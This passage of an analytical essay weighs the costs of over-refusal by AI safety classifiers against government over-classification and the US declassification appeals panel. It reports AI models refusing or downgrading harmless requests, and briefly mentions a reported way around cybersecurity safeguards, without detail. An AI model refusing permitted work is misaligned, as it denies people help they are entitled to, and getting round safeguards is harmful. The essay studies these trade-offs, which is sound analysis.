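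However, the right λ depends on both the cost ratio and how common harmful requests are. Equal weights fit a cost ratio of 1 to 1 if half of all requests are harmful, but 49 to 1 if only 2% are. At 2%, a λ of 0.98 would correspond to a cost ratio of 2,401 to 1. The method made little difference to Qwen2.5 7B. On Mistral 7B, it cut successful attacks from 46% to 12% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 14% to 21%.

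Qi and colleagues reduce unnecessary refusals without training the model. Their software runs the model with and without the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" and compares the probabilities of the next word. Words that the instruction makes more likely are probably refusal words. If the two sets of probabilities largely agree, the software raises the probabilities of those words, and otherwise it lowers them. Across three small models, refusals of harmless requests fell from 29.5% to 19.2% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13 percentage points. On Llama 3, refusals of harmless requests fell by 16 points, but answers to malicious ones rose by 0.18 points. If the two kinds of request are equally common, that change is an improvement as long as answering a malicious request is less than about 89 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

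Kim and Kumar's remedy is to reward the model on harmful requests for harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and separately for a safe final answer. They hope that a model that has thought through the dangerous reading of a request will recognize when that reading doesn't apply. When one combined reward covered the whole response, the reasoning became increasingly harmful and answers to harmless requests got worse. The method worked only when the reasoning and the answer each received their own reward.

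The resulting model has only 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 0.930 on a combination of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its final answers. The combination is a quadratic mean, which favors models with uneven scores, so a model that refused everything could score 0.71. The trained model was also harder to mislead when an attacker wrote the start of its reasoning. But its reasoning can contain harmful material, so a developer would have to hide the reasoning from users.

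Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, give a reason to be wary of simpler fixes. They found 11 directions inside small models that correspond to different kinds of refusal, such as safety refusals and complaints that a request is incomplete. They then pushed Gemma 2 9B along each direction, using 200 requests chosen so that it initially refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless ones. Every direction made it refuse at least 92% of both. The directions changed the wording of the refusals, but the proportion of correct decisions stayed at about half. Like lowering a threshold, pushing the model this way makes it more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

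All these experiments used models with at most 20 billion parameters, partly because researchers need access to a model's internals. The strongest models of late 2026 may represent these distinctions much better.

### Classifiers in front of the chatbot

A developer can leave the main model unchanged and use a separate classifier to block dangerous exchanges, which makes false alarms easier to count. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase, about 19 conversations, wasn't statistically significant.

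*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. A first classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms only add computing time. It plays the same role as an undecided band, except that a second program reviews the uncertain cases.

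The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the false-alarm rate can't be higher than that, but most flags could still be wrong. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches it. It would also stop about 49 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags would be mistakes. Whether that is too many depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, just as it does for an archive with few secrets.

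Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, also built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful queries in tests and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the developers validated it on just over 300 artificial prompts to protect users' privacy.

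A perfect score on so few harmless prompts is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96%. If both percentages come from the same test, only about 40 to 100 of the prompts could have been harmless. Even with no errors on 100 harmless prompts, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 60 times the rate at which the newer Constitutional Classifiers flag anything. Anthropic says early data from real conversations suggests the classifier works well, which is better evidence than the test, but its announcement gave no rate.

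Anthropic accepted far more false alarms with Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. When classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. At launch this happened in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic, but it applied to most requests about biology and chemistry. A low overall rate can therefore hide that some users get the weaker model most of the time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker one.

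Anthropic made its classifiers stricter within weeks of a single report, in which Amazon researchers described a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded to the report with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. A minor but visible miss led to more over-refusal, as we would expect from one-sided feedback.

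Complaints can also work in the other direction when users know what happened. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard against some work on developing AI models. After criticism, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Answers between yes and no

Sending a request to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it. Suppose the weaker model's answer is worth v to a harmless user, where a full answer is worth 1, and is no use to an attacker. Falling back is then better than giving the full answer when

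p > (1 − v) / (1 − v + K).

With v at 0.8 and K at 49, the threshold is about 0.004, a fifth of the threshold for a flat refusal. A bonus of 0.8 for every refusal gave almost the same threshold, but the user got nothing when the model refused. A developer with a good fallback can reasonably use it much more often than a refusal. But v varies between users. A student with a question about cells may lose almost nothing by using the weaker model, while a drug researcher may find it useless.

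OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that is high only if a response is both safe and helpful. A response can help by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. If someone asks for the fatal dose of a painkiller, for example, the model might instead state the maximum safe dose and the signs of an overdose. A bare refusal is safe but earns little reward, so training favors safe responses that also include something useful.

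The scheme scores the response rather than the user's intentions, which are often impossible to know. But it has no large penalty for rare disasters. An unsafe response earns zero, about the same as a useless one. If a safe alternative reliably earns 0.7, a full answer worth 1 when safe has the higher expected reward until its chance of being unsafe reaches 30%. The threshold would fall to 2% only if the alternative earned 0.98. For weapons and similar subjects, a developer would still need a harsher penalty or a separate classifier.

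### The case for blocking harmless requests

Anthropic describes its false alarms as partly deliberate. Its classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and the company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the reasons. The model can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and a capable attacker can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Harmless and harmful work can also look identical. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model's release to everyone by weeks or months.

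The argument is strong when the harm could be enormous. Suppose wrongly blocking a biology question costs a user $1, and an attack would do $100 billion of damage. Blocking is then worthwhile if even one question in 100 billion would lead to an attack that wouldn't otherwise happen, a probability too small for any test to measure.

But the same arithmetic would justify blocking a question about photosynthesis, because nobody can prove that its risk is below one in 100 billion either. The argument needs to be limited to questions that could plausibly matter. Anthropic's standard is whether the model gives an attacker abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, which excludes most of a biology textbook. Blocking a question can also do more than $1 of harm, because people may die if the block delays a new treatment.

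In August 2026, two months after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, although it published no miss rate with the announcement. If the new version does catch them, most of the early fallbacks came from a crude classifier and could have been avoided without giving up caution. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to a weaker model unless the user has special access. For its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, Anthropic also uses signals about how far it can trust an account, which may help it tell a researcher from an attacker when their requests look the same.

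### From requests to documents

The reward arithmetic also applies to software that labels documents, with a restrictive label in place of a refusal. The sampling problem applies only in part, because a developer who already has the correct label for each training document can train the model on that label, even if the model would never have produced it.

The findings about surface words plausibly apply to documents, but this is untested. A model that refuses a question about killing a video game character might also mark a history of reactor safety as sensitive because it mentions uranium. But in Hu's tests, some general-purpose models flagged far too little harmful content, so safety training doesn't make every model an over-cautious labeler. Labeling also differs from refusing because a label depends on how the rules classify a text, rather than on what a user might do with an answer.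 Nobody in these studies checked whether the internal directions that control refusal also affect a model's choice between "Secret" and "unclassified".

Graded responses have a close equivalent in redaction, since an agency can black out one paragraph instead of withholding the whole file. But someone has to choose the paragraph. A closed file also holds up a researcher for longer than a refusal holds up a user, who can rephrase the question in seconds.

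A language model might also refuse to label a sensitive document. A file on nerve agents contains the kind of text that can trigger a refusal from a safety-trained model or a block from a separate classifier, even if the agency asks only for a label. The trouble that independent testers had with Fable 5 suggests that a legitimate purpose doesn't always prevent a block. None of these studies measured how often models refuse to label sensitive text.

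The effect of a refusal depends on how the surrounding software treats a missing label. Suppose a model refuses 5% of 10,000 documents at random and 2% of the documents are sensitive. If the software restricts unlabeled documents, refusals become over-labeling, and it would restrict 500 documents, about 490 of them harmless. If it releases unlabeled documents, it would release about ten sensitive ones, and probably more in practice, because a model is more likely to refuse the documents that most need protection. An agency should count refusals separately in its tests and send those documents to a person. It should also record which model produced each label, in case the system switched to a weaker model partway through the archive.

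## Do appeals correct over-labeling?

Appeals can correct over-labeling only in documents that someone knows about and can contest. Americans who take a classified document to the government's highest appeals panel usually get at least part of it released. But the panel decided only 14 public appeals in fiscal 2024 and had about 1,200 waiting, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Its rulings can noticeably reduce over-labeling only if agencies also apply them to other documents.

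### Two ways to contest a label

An employee with authorized access to a classified document can challenge its label within the agency. If the agency doesn't respond within 120 days, or doesn't answer an internal appeal within 90, the employee can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), under regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces. The panel prioritizes these cases because it gets so few. In fiscal 2023 it received one and closed it without a ruling because the challenge didn't meet the requirements, according to ISOO (2024). In fiscal 2024 it ruled on one from the National Security Agency, upholding the classification but telling the agency how to mark the individual portions.

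Only these employees can both read a document and contest its label, so they could catch errors that no outsider would find. But an employee gains little by challenging a colleague's label unless the agency rewards successful challenges.

Members of the public can request declassification through mandatory declassification review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions* sets out the steps. The agency has a year to decide on a request and 180 days to answer an internal appeal. The requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) within 60 days of a final refusal or of the agency missing either deadline. The panel won't take a case if a lawsuit over the same information is pending, or if a court or the panel has reviewed that information in the past two years.

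The State, Defense and Justice departments each have a member on the panel, as do the National Security Council, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the National Archives. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel discusses CIA information. The panel can uphold the agency's decision, reverse all or part of it, or send the case back. A reversal needs a majority of the members present, so an agency can't block it alone. The head of the agency then has 60 days to ask the President to overrule the panel, and the information stays classified in the meantime.

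William Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, credits majority voting for the panel's reputation for fairness. Writing in 2017 on Unredacted, the archive's blog, he gave the example of a 1964 memo to President Johnson about the emergency authorization of nuclear weapons. Defense agencies had refused to release its substance, but in 1998 the panel ruled for full release. The panel is independent of any one agency, but all its members are executive branch officials, several of them from departments that classify a great deal.

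### The panel's record

The table shows the panel's decisions on documents in appeals from the public. The early total comes from FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, the figures through 2019 from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), and the fiscal 2024 figures from ISOO's annual report.

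| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Nothing more released | Share with more released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early total, from 1996 | 1,195 | 291 | 477 | 427 | 64% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| All years, 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 998 | 1,367 | 803 | 75% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

The yearly figures vary widely because they cover few documents. A single large appeal can change them, so the drop in 2019 and the higher figure for 2024 don't establish a trend.

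"Released in part" can also mean anything from one more sentence to nearly the whole document. In fiscal 2024 the panel fully released 61% of the documents it reviewed, but those documents contained only 140 of the 436 pages, or 32%. The six documents it released in part contained another 258 pages. ISOO didn't report how much of those pages remained blacked out.

### What a high reversal rate shows

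People choose which documents to appeal, so we cannot conclude from appeals that about three-quarters of classified documents are over-labeled.

The National Archives lists the three people who received the most documents through the panel from 2015 to 2019. The panel released more material from 70 of Michael Ravnitzky's 73 documents (96%), 227 of Peter Pesavento's 244 (93%) and 66 of Burr's 95 (69%). The same panel ruled on all of these in the same five years, so the gap probably reflects what each person chose to request. These three were listed because they received so many documents, so their success rates may not be typical of other appellants.

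Suppose an agency keeps 10,000 documents closed, researchers appeal 100 of them, and the panel finds that 75 were over-labeled. The agency has then over-labeled at least 75 documents. If the researchers found every mistake, the over-labeling rate is 0.75%. If the other 9,900 documents were also over-labeled, it is 99.75%. The reversal rate is 75% in both cases. Appeals can establish a minimum number of errors, but estimating the over-labeling rate takes a random audit.

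Selection can also lower the reversal rate. Agencies usually release at least part of a document on first request, so the documents that reach the panel should be harder to release than average. Appellants also can't read the passages they contest, so they can't pick out the agency's weak cases as accurately as someone who knows what the document contains. If the agencies had carefully considered and refused all these requests, a 75% reversal rate would be strong evidence that they were too cautious about them.

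However, more than half of the pending appeals are there because an agency missed its deadline to respond, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). When the panel releases a document in one of those cases, it isn't overruling a reviewer's refusal, and the agency might have released the document itself if it had reviewed it. The published totals don't separate these cases from actual refusals.

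Information can also become harmless while an appeal waits. On August 31, 2026, ISOO announced the release of 38 documents from the files of an assistant to J. Edgar Hoover, the longtime director of the FBI. The National Archives' *ISCAP Appeals Status Log* explains that an appeal's number begins with the fiscal year in which the panel received it. This appeal was number 2008-026, so the panel took about 18 years. The delay is a weak excuse for the original secrecy here, because the documents date from 1950 to 1975 and even the newest was over 30 years old when the appeal arrived. Delay matters more for records that were recent when someone requested them.

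The biggest gap in this evidence is documents that nobody appeals because nobody outside the government knows they exist. A historian can sometimes infer a memo's existence from a reference in another record, but a requester has to identify a document well enough for the agency to find it. As a result, appeals tend to cover presidential papers and famous crises more than routine files, where over-labeling may be more or less common.

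### A queue measured in decades

The panel has decided fewer appeals as its backlog has grown:

| Fiscal year | New public appeals | Appeals decided | Appeals pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87 | 49 | 221 |
| 2018 | 106 | 37 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 60 | 24 | 1,286 |
| 2023 | 14 | 18 | over 1,200 |
| 2024 | 34 | 14 | about 1,200 |

At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to rule on the pending appeals, even if no new ones arrived. It also closed 44 appeals in fiscal 2024 without a ruling, because they didn't qualify or the appellants withdrew them. In total, 58 appeals left the queue that year and 34 joined it. At that rate, the queue would take about 50 years to clear.

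New appeals have become much rarer since 2018, but this doesn't mean that agencies are over-labeling less. People may be filing fewer appeals because a decision could come after they have finished their book or retired. In 2022 the panel released notes of the 9/11 Commission's interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney. That appeal had taken close to a decade (Han, 2022, *9/11 Commission's 2004 Interview of Bush and Cheney Declassified*). On March 16, 2026, ISOO announced rulings on appeals that the panel had received between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2019, including one about naval reports on the 1983 invasion of Grenada.

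Most of those who remain in the queue are people who can wait. LLRX, an online journal about law and technology, counted appeals in the panel's 2024 log and found that three researchers had filed 820 of the 1,195 pending ones (69%): Allan Johnson (424), Burr (269) and Pesavento (127). The article also gives a total of 1,336 pending appeals, which would make their share 61%. On either count, the panel spends much of its time on three people's questions, and journalists can rarely use the process. The appellants do seem to want answers, since none withdrew when the panel's staff asked whether they were still interested.

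LLRX also found that the panel was still waiting for agencies to send the records in 400 cases, 290 of which dated from before 2018. The panel can't release a document until the agency sends it, so the delay keeps the document closed.

Appellants get less leeway with deadlines than agencies do. In one case, a requester seeking records held by the FBI appealed to the agency on August 24, 2021. The FBI missed its 180-day deadline, which allowed the requester to appeal to ISCAP between February 20 and April 21, 2022. The requester's appeal to ISCAP arrived after that window, so ISCAP rejected it, and the requester lost the chance to go to the panel over the FBI's delay. The FBI still hadn't decided the original appeal, and ISCAP noted in its rejection letter that the agency was required to keep working on it.

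### The August 2026 changes

In a notice dated August 17, ISOO (2026) changed how the panel handles its cases. The staff must tell an agency about an appeal within 30 days of receiving it and request the necessary information. The agency then has 60 days to send everything, or to explain what is missing and when it will arrive.

The panel can now vote to send groups of overdue cases back to the agencies, a step called remand. An agency that missed the one-year deadline for a first decision gets another year. One that missed the 180-day deadline for an internal appeal gets another 180 days. In either case, the agency also gets 30 more days to allow for the panel's notification. The cases stay on the panel's docket, and its staff will track them.

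Agencies often release something once they review a request, so remands could clear a large part of the queue and give the panel more time for real disputes. But a 2013 rule already required agencies to keep working on overdue requests after the requester went to the panel, and evidently many didn't. The notice sets no penalty for missing the new deadline. If agencies miss this one too, the main effect will be that people who have waited for years wait another year.

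Michael Thomas, ISOO's director, also wants the panel to look for appeals that could set a precedent, so that one ruling on a category of information resolves several cases. This is probably the more promising change, because at 14 decisions a year the panel can't clear its docket one appeal at a time. It might if each ruling covered dozens of similar documents.

The notice requires agencies to apply the rulings beyond the cases the panel hears. They must revise their classification and declassification guides to reflect each ruling and consider the rulings in their own decisions. They must also tell the panel about other pending appeals that a ruling might affect, and appellants can do the same. According to ISOO, the panel's staff will require agencies to confirm that they have made the changes, and inspectors will help check the guides.

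### Have the rulings changed agencies' habits?

The panel's supporters hoped from the beginning that its decisions would affect documents it never saw. In 1999 Roslyn Mazer, who then chaired it, said they could affect many thousands. Burr argued in 2017 that this hadn't happened. The executive order told agencies only that they "shall consider" the rulings, and the CIA and the Defense Department kept refusing to release the same kinds of documents. LLRX later made the same complaint, comparing the agencies to lower courts that ignore an appeals court.

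Burr is one of the most frequent appellants, so he has an interest in the outcome, though he praises the panel. His evidence is mostly his own experience of repeated denials. The panel's totals offer a rough check. If agencies had learned from the rulings, they would have released the easy documents themselves, and the panel should have upheld more of their decisions on the harder ones that remained. But subtracting the early total from the 1996–2019 total shows that the panel upheld agencies' decisions on only 19% of the later documents, compared with 36% of the earlier ones.

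This fits Burr's argument but doesn't prove it. Appellants may have learned which kinds of documents the panel releases and chosen better cases. The panel's standards may have loosened, or the documents may have been older by the time it read them.

The panel has clearly changed some written rules. Besides ruling on appeals, it approves the declassification guides that agencies use to decide which old information to keep secret, and by August 2019 it had approved new ones from 23 agencies. Reviewers using these guides must consider what the panel has already released, and they may withhold only the specific information that the panel has allowed the agency to exempt. The panel also approved a significant narrowing of the Defense Department's power to withhold old information because its release might harm foreign relations. A guide can affect far more documents than an appeal, so the panel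 may have done more to reduce over-labeling through the guides than through its rulings on individual documents. However, nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers released more as a result.

The guides for classifying new documents are in worse condition. ISOO reviewed 38 of them in fiscal 2023 and found that 70% lacked at least one required element. About a third didn't give a classification level for each piece of information, and agencies hadn't reviewed 16% of the guides in the previous five years. In fiscal 2024, eight of the nine guides ISOO examined were deficient. Some deficiencies, such as a missing contact name, don't cause over-labeling, but a guide that nobody has reviewed for five years can't reflect a recent ruling.

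The new duty addresses a weakness, but ISOO may struggle to enforce it. At nine guides a year, inspectors would need over two centuries to read the more than 2,000 that agencies had in fiscal 2017. They could start with the guides that a particular ruling affects. But an agency can revise a guide without its staff changing their habits, so inspectors would also need to compare the agency's decisions on similar documents before and after the ruling.

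### Appeals against software

Software can apply a ruling more consistently than thousands of officials can, but only if the agency updates the rules or data that determine the software's labels. The August notice doesn't mention software. A classifier trained on the old decisions will keep reproducing them if the agency revises only its guide.

Adding a successful appeal to the training data as one more example barely changes the scores of similar documents. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, the middle group contains 1,500 documents, 75 of them sensitive, and each gets a score of 0.05. One more harmless example lowers the score to 0.04997. The developer would need more than 2,250 successful appeals to bring the score below the 0.02 threshold.

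Now suppose that 600 of the 1,500 are routine reports on trade fairs, none of them sensitive, and the panel rules that such reports need no protection. If the agency changes the labels on all the similar reports in its training data, the classifier can learn the distinction. A single appeal then reduces the number of over-labeled documents from 1,625 to 1,025. The agency should still check a sample before releasing the reports in bulk. A trade fair report could also name a confidential source, as the hypothetical cable from 2001 did, and a ruling about trade fairs wouldn't make it safe to release that source's name.

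People appeal restrictions but not releases, so appeals are also one-sided feedback. A classifier trained on successful appeals as if they were typical documents could become too lax.

Appeals would also need far more reviewers. If software restricted a million documents and people contested 1% of them, the resulting 10,000 appeals would take the panel about 700 years at its 2024 pace. Agencies would have to decide most appeals themselves and leave the panel to settle questions that affect many documents. Rerunning the same model would be cheap, but it would probably repeat the original mistake. The reviewer should be a person who wasn't responsible for the first decision and who judges the document before seeing the software's label.

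The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a fuller procedure for online platforms, which also make enormous numbers of restriction decisions. Platforms of every size generally have to tell users what they restricted, why, and whether they used automated means. All but the smallest must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they can't decide those complaints by automated means alone. Users of these larger platforms who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

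Platform users have a major advantage over people who request government records. They wrote the post, so they can compare it with the platform's rules and explain where the platform went wrong, while requesters have to argue about text they have never seen. An agency that copied the European procedure would therefore still need a reviewer who looks for weaknesses in the label without waiting for the requester to name them.

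Chatbot users also know what they asked, but they can contest a restriction only if they find out about it. While Fable 5's safeguard against some AI development work was hidden, the people it affected didn't know there was a restriction to contest. Anthropic's special access for professionals can help a researcher more than an appeal would, because it also prevents later blocks. But it exempts that person without correcting the classifier, so a student who asks the same harmless question still gets the weaker model. Anthropic's August 2026 rewrite of its biology rules also helped people who had never complained.

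Deadlines are the hardest part to get right. The American process has many, but a document stays closed when an agency misses one, so delay has the same effect as refusal. Releasing every overdue document would fix that but would also expose real secrets whenever an agency fell behind. A safer rule would move an overdue case to a reviewer outside the agency, with the document already attached. The agency would then lose control of the decision by being late, and it couldn't stall the case by failing to send the document.

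### Reasons that don't reveal the secret

Appellants need to know why a label was applied so they can argue against it, but a detailed reason can reveal the information that the label protects. For example, the explanation "This paragraph names our informant in the port authority" would reveal that the port authority has an informant in it.

The panel usually explains a redaction by naming the legal category and describing the subject in general terms. In ISOO's *9/11 Commission Records Declassified by the ISCAP*, the code on the redactions refers to vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and plans related to national security. ISOO adds that the hidden passages would reveal how officials carried out plans to keep the government running in an emergency. This tells readers what kind of information is withheld without revealing the plans. When the panel upheld the secrecy of a 1963 telegram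 this year, it cited the exemption for human intelligence.

Even this much can help an appellant. Someone who knows that the issue is a human source could show that the government has already named the person. "National security" alone doesn't help them, because it could apply to any classified document. LLRX complains that the panel, unlike a court, publishes no real opinions explaining its reasoning, which makes it harder for agencies and appellants to apply a ruling to the next case.

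An agency can write a full explanation for reviewers with clearances and a shorter one for the requester. The short version could give the exemption, the general subject, the kind of harm and the date the label ends. The reviewer should check that the short version truthfully summarizes the full one. Otherwise, an agency could claim to be protecting intelligence sources when it is hiding an embarrassing mistake.

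When software assigns the labels, explaining a score can also reveal sensitive information. The words that raised a document's score are useful to a reviewer, but the requester shouldn't see them because they may include the informant's name or village. Exact scores can be dangerous too if outsiders can submit text to the system. Someone could change one detail at a time and use the scores to learn which facts the classifier treats as sensitive. A chatbot's developer has the same reason to tell a user which policy a request triggered without giving the score.

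When the existence of a record is itself secret, the CIA may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one, which lawyers call a Glomar response. This works only if the agency gives the same answer when it has no records, since otherwise the answer would reveal that it has some. ISOO reported two cases in 2026 in which the panel upheld such a response. The requesters couldn't have argued about the contents of records that might not exist, so they depended almost entirely on the panel's access and independence. Agencies could publish how often they give this answer and how often the panel upholds it without revealing whether any particular record exists, as long as the totals are large enough.

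## What would make over-labeling cost something?

Appeals can correct a label only after an official has applied it. Other proposals would make officials hesitate beforehand, for example by charging for each classification, capping the number or requiring a written reason. Most of these remain untested. The reforms with the best record instead let people other than the original classifier question what was secret.

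### What has been tried

Steven Aftergood, a longtime critic of government secrecy, looked through decades of mostly failed reforms for the few that had worked. His summary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Government Secrecy* (2009), singles out the interagency appeals panel and the Energy Department's 1995 review of its classification guides. According to Aftergood's *If in Doubt, Classify* (2008), the review's guiding principle was to classify only on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security".

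The reviewers recommended declassifying hundreds of categories of information, and most were declassified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy System to Undergo "Thoughtful Scrutiny"* (2016). The Defense Department blocked some proposals, including one about where the United States had once kept nuclear weapons. The review had an unusual advantage in Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, who personally wanted less secrecy.

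President Obama's 2009 order required every agency to review its guides in a similar way every five years. In the first round, agencies cancelled or consolidated 869 of 3,103 guides (28%), according to *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (Lin, 2014). However, a consolidated guide can classify exactly the same facts as the guides it replaced.

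*Could Secrecy Caps Reduce Over-Classification?* (Schwellenbach, 2013) reports that original classification decisions, which create new secrets, fell by 42% between fiscal 2011 and fiscal 2012. They fell by another 20% the next year, to 58,974, and ISOO gave the guide reviews part of the credit for this second drop. But the improvement had stalled by fiscal 2017, when there were 58,501 decisions.

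Derivative decisions are far more common, and their number ended up about where it started. In *Secrecy's End* (2021), Hathaway gives 54 million for 2009, 92 million for 2011 and about 50 million by the end of Obama's presidency. Agencies counted so badly that neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence about the reforms.

### A price for each label

Herbert Lin, a scientist at the National Research Council, argues that officials overuse classification partly because it costs them nothing. He would give each office a budget for classified writing and charge it by the word. The office could spend any savings on other work but would have to cover overruns from its other funds.

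Lin estimates a rough price for each classification decision by dividing the system's $11.6 billion cost in fiscal 2013 by about 80 million decisions. The result is $145, or about $3.60 a word for a 40-word Secret paragraph. He assumes a Top Secret word should cost ten times as much. A document with 4,000 unclassified words, 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words would then cost $8,820. If the author lazily marked every paragraph Top Secret, the same document would cost $167,400.

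The charge applies to correct labels as well as needless ones, which looks like a serious flaw. But when missed secrets are much worse than over-labels, it hardly matters. Suppose an official ignores the harm that over-labeling does to other people and pays a charge c for every label. She will apply the label when

p ≥ c / C_miss.

If adding a label carries no charge, the labeler labels everything. Suppose instead that each label carries a charge equal to the harm of one over-label, and that the labeler considers a missed secret 49 times as bad as an over-label. She then labels a document when the probability that it is secret exceeds 1/49, or about 0.0204. The best threshold for everyone is 0.02. The two thresholds are close because nearly all documents near them are harmless, so a charge on every label has nearly the same effect as a charge on only the wrong ones, and nobody has to find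 out which labels were wrong.

The charge's effect depends on what the official fears. If she expects a missed secret to hurt her ten times as much as it should, her threshold drops to about 0.002 and she labels all 10,000 documents in the earlier example. If both errors were equally harmful, the same charge would stop her from labeling anything she wasn't certain about.

Lin expects officials to game the system, and thinks some of the gaming would help. Officials might mention fewer secrets or gather them into fewer paragraphs, which would make the rest easier to release. Merging paragraphs wouldn't avoid the charge, because it is per word. A reviewer of Lin's draft worried that analysts would leave out details their colleagues needed. Lin replies that short memos are easier to use, and that one has to weigh the occasional loss against how much more unclassified information people could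 share. He doesn't offer evidence for either point.

A weaker part of the proposal would use the same score to decide how securely to store a document. A one-line note naming an informant would score very low and so get little protection. Lin answers that the analyst could add more classified words, but that would defeat the purpose of charging for them.

No agency appears to have tried the scheme. Lin suggests starting in a few offices, or just showing people their scores without charging them.

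The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023* (2023) proposed a levy, which is a looser kind of price. Agencies would have paid into funds for declassification, and those that classified the most new records would have paid the most, according to Federal News Network. BillTrack50's last entry for the bill is a referral to the Senate Intelligence Committee. A companion bill became law that December, according to *Cornyn, Warner Bill to Reform Security Classification System Signed Into Law* (2023) from Senator John Cornyn's office, but the sponsors' summary from Senator Mark Warner's office lists the charge only under the bill that stalled.

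In September 2026 Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed that each agency add up what it spends on classification, including clearances, secure rooms and classified networks, and invest 10% of the total in declassification. The government spent over $16 billion on protecting classified information in 2015, according to Souza and colleagues, so the levy could have raised about $1.6 billion that year. That would pay for many reviewers, but it would do little to discourage an official from marking another memo Secret, because one more memo adds almost nothing to the cost of a secure network that is already running.

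Software has no budget to protect, so a penalty for over-labeling affects its labels only if somebody builds it into the threshold. The simplest way to do this is for the agency to declare a cost ratio for each kind of information and publish as much of the list as it safely can. It should also record the threshold and whether the developer already weighted the training data, so that nobody applies the penalty twice. Hathaway wants AI to help identify overclassification, but warns that an agency could set its tolerance for risk so low that the software increases overclassification instead. A declared ratio would let an inspector detect this. As an equivalent to the levy, an agency could reserve a tenth of its spending on automated labeling for people who reread what the software restricts.

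### A ceiling on labels

Hathaway suggests capping each agency at its average number of classified documents over the previous three years. An agency that needed more could buy unused allowances from another, or the caps could shrink every year, with financial penalties for missing the target.

A cap based on past numbers gives the most generous allowance to the agencies that overclassified most, and officials who expect the cap have a reason to classify more before it starts. Lin rejects simple caps for another reason: whoever sets one can raise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Trading allowances makes this harder, because an agency that wants to classify more has to find a seller. The market price would reflect how much agencies value the ability to classify, but not how much over-labeling harms everyone else.

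A ceiling on the number of labels an AI system can assign has the same weaknesses, but it forces people to make a decision that a threshold can hide. In the example of 10,000 documents, a system with a cost ratio of 49 to 1 labels the top 500 documents and the middle 1,500. If the agency allows only 1,000 labels, 500 are left for the middle group after the top group is labeled. Every document in the middle group has the same score of 0.05, so the software can't rank them, and someone has to decide which secrets matter most.

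Suppose the middle group contains three subjects, each with 500 documents and 25 secrets. The agency considers missing a secret about living informants 120 times as bad as an over-label. The ratio is 20 for equipment maintenance and seven for old negotiating positions, so the average is still 49.

| Middle-group documents labeled | Total labels | Wrongly labeled | Missed secrets | Expected cost |
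|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,500, no ceiling | 2,000 | 1,625 | 40 | 3,585 |
| 500 at random | 1,000 | 675 | 90 | 5,085 |
| The 500 about informants | 1,000 | 675 | 90 | 3,310 |

A ceiling applied blindly is worse than no ceiling. If the agency ranks the subjects first, it is better off with the ceiling, even though it misses 50 more secrets. An official has to approve leaving those 50 open, and will probably find that uncomfortable. But the old system also left 40 secrets open in the bottom group, without anyone having to acknowledge it.

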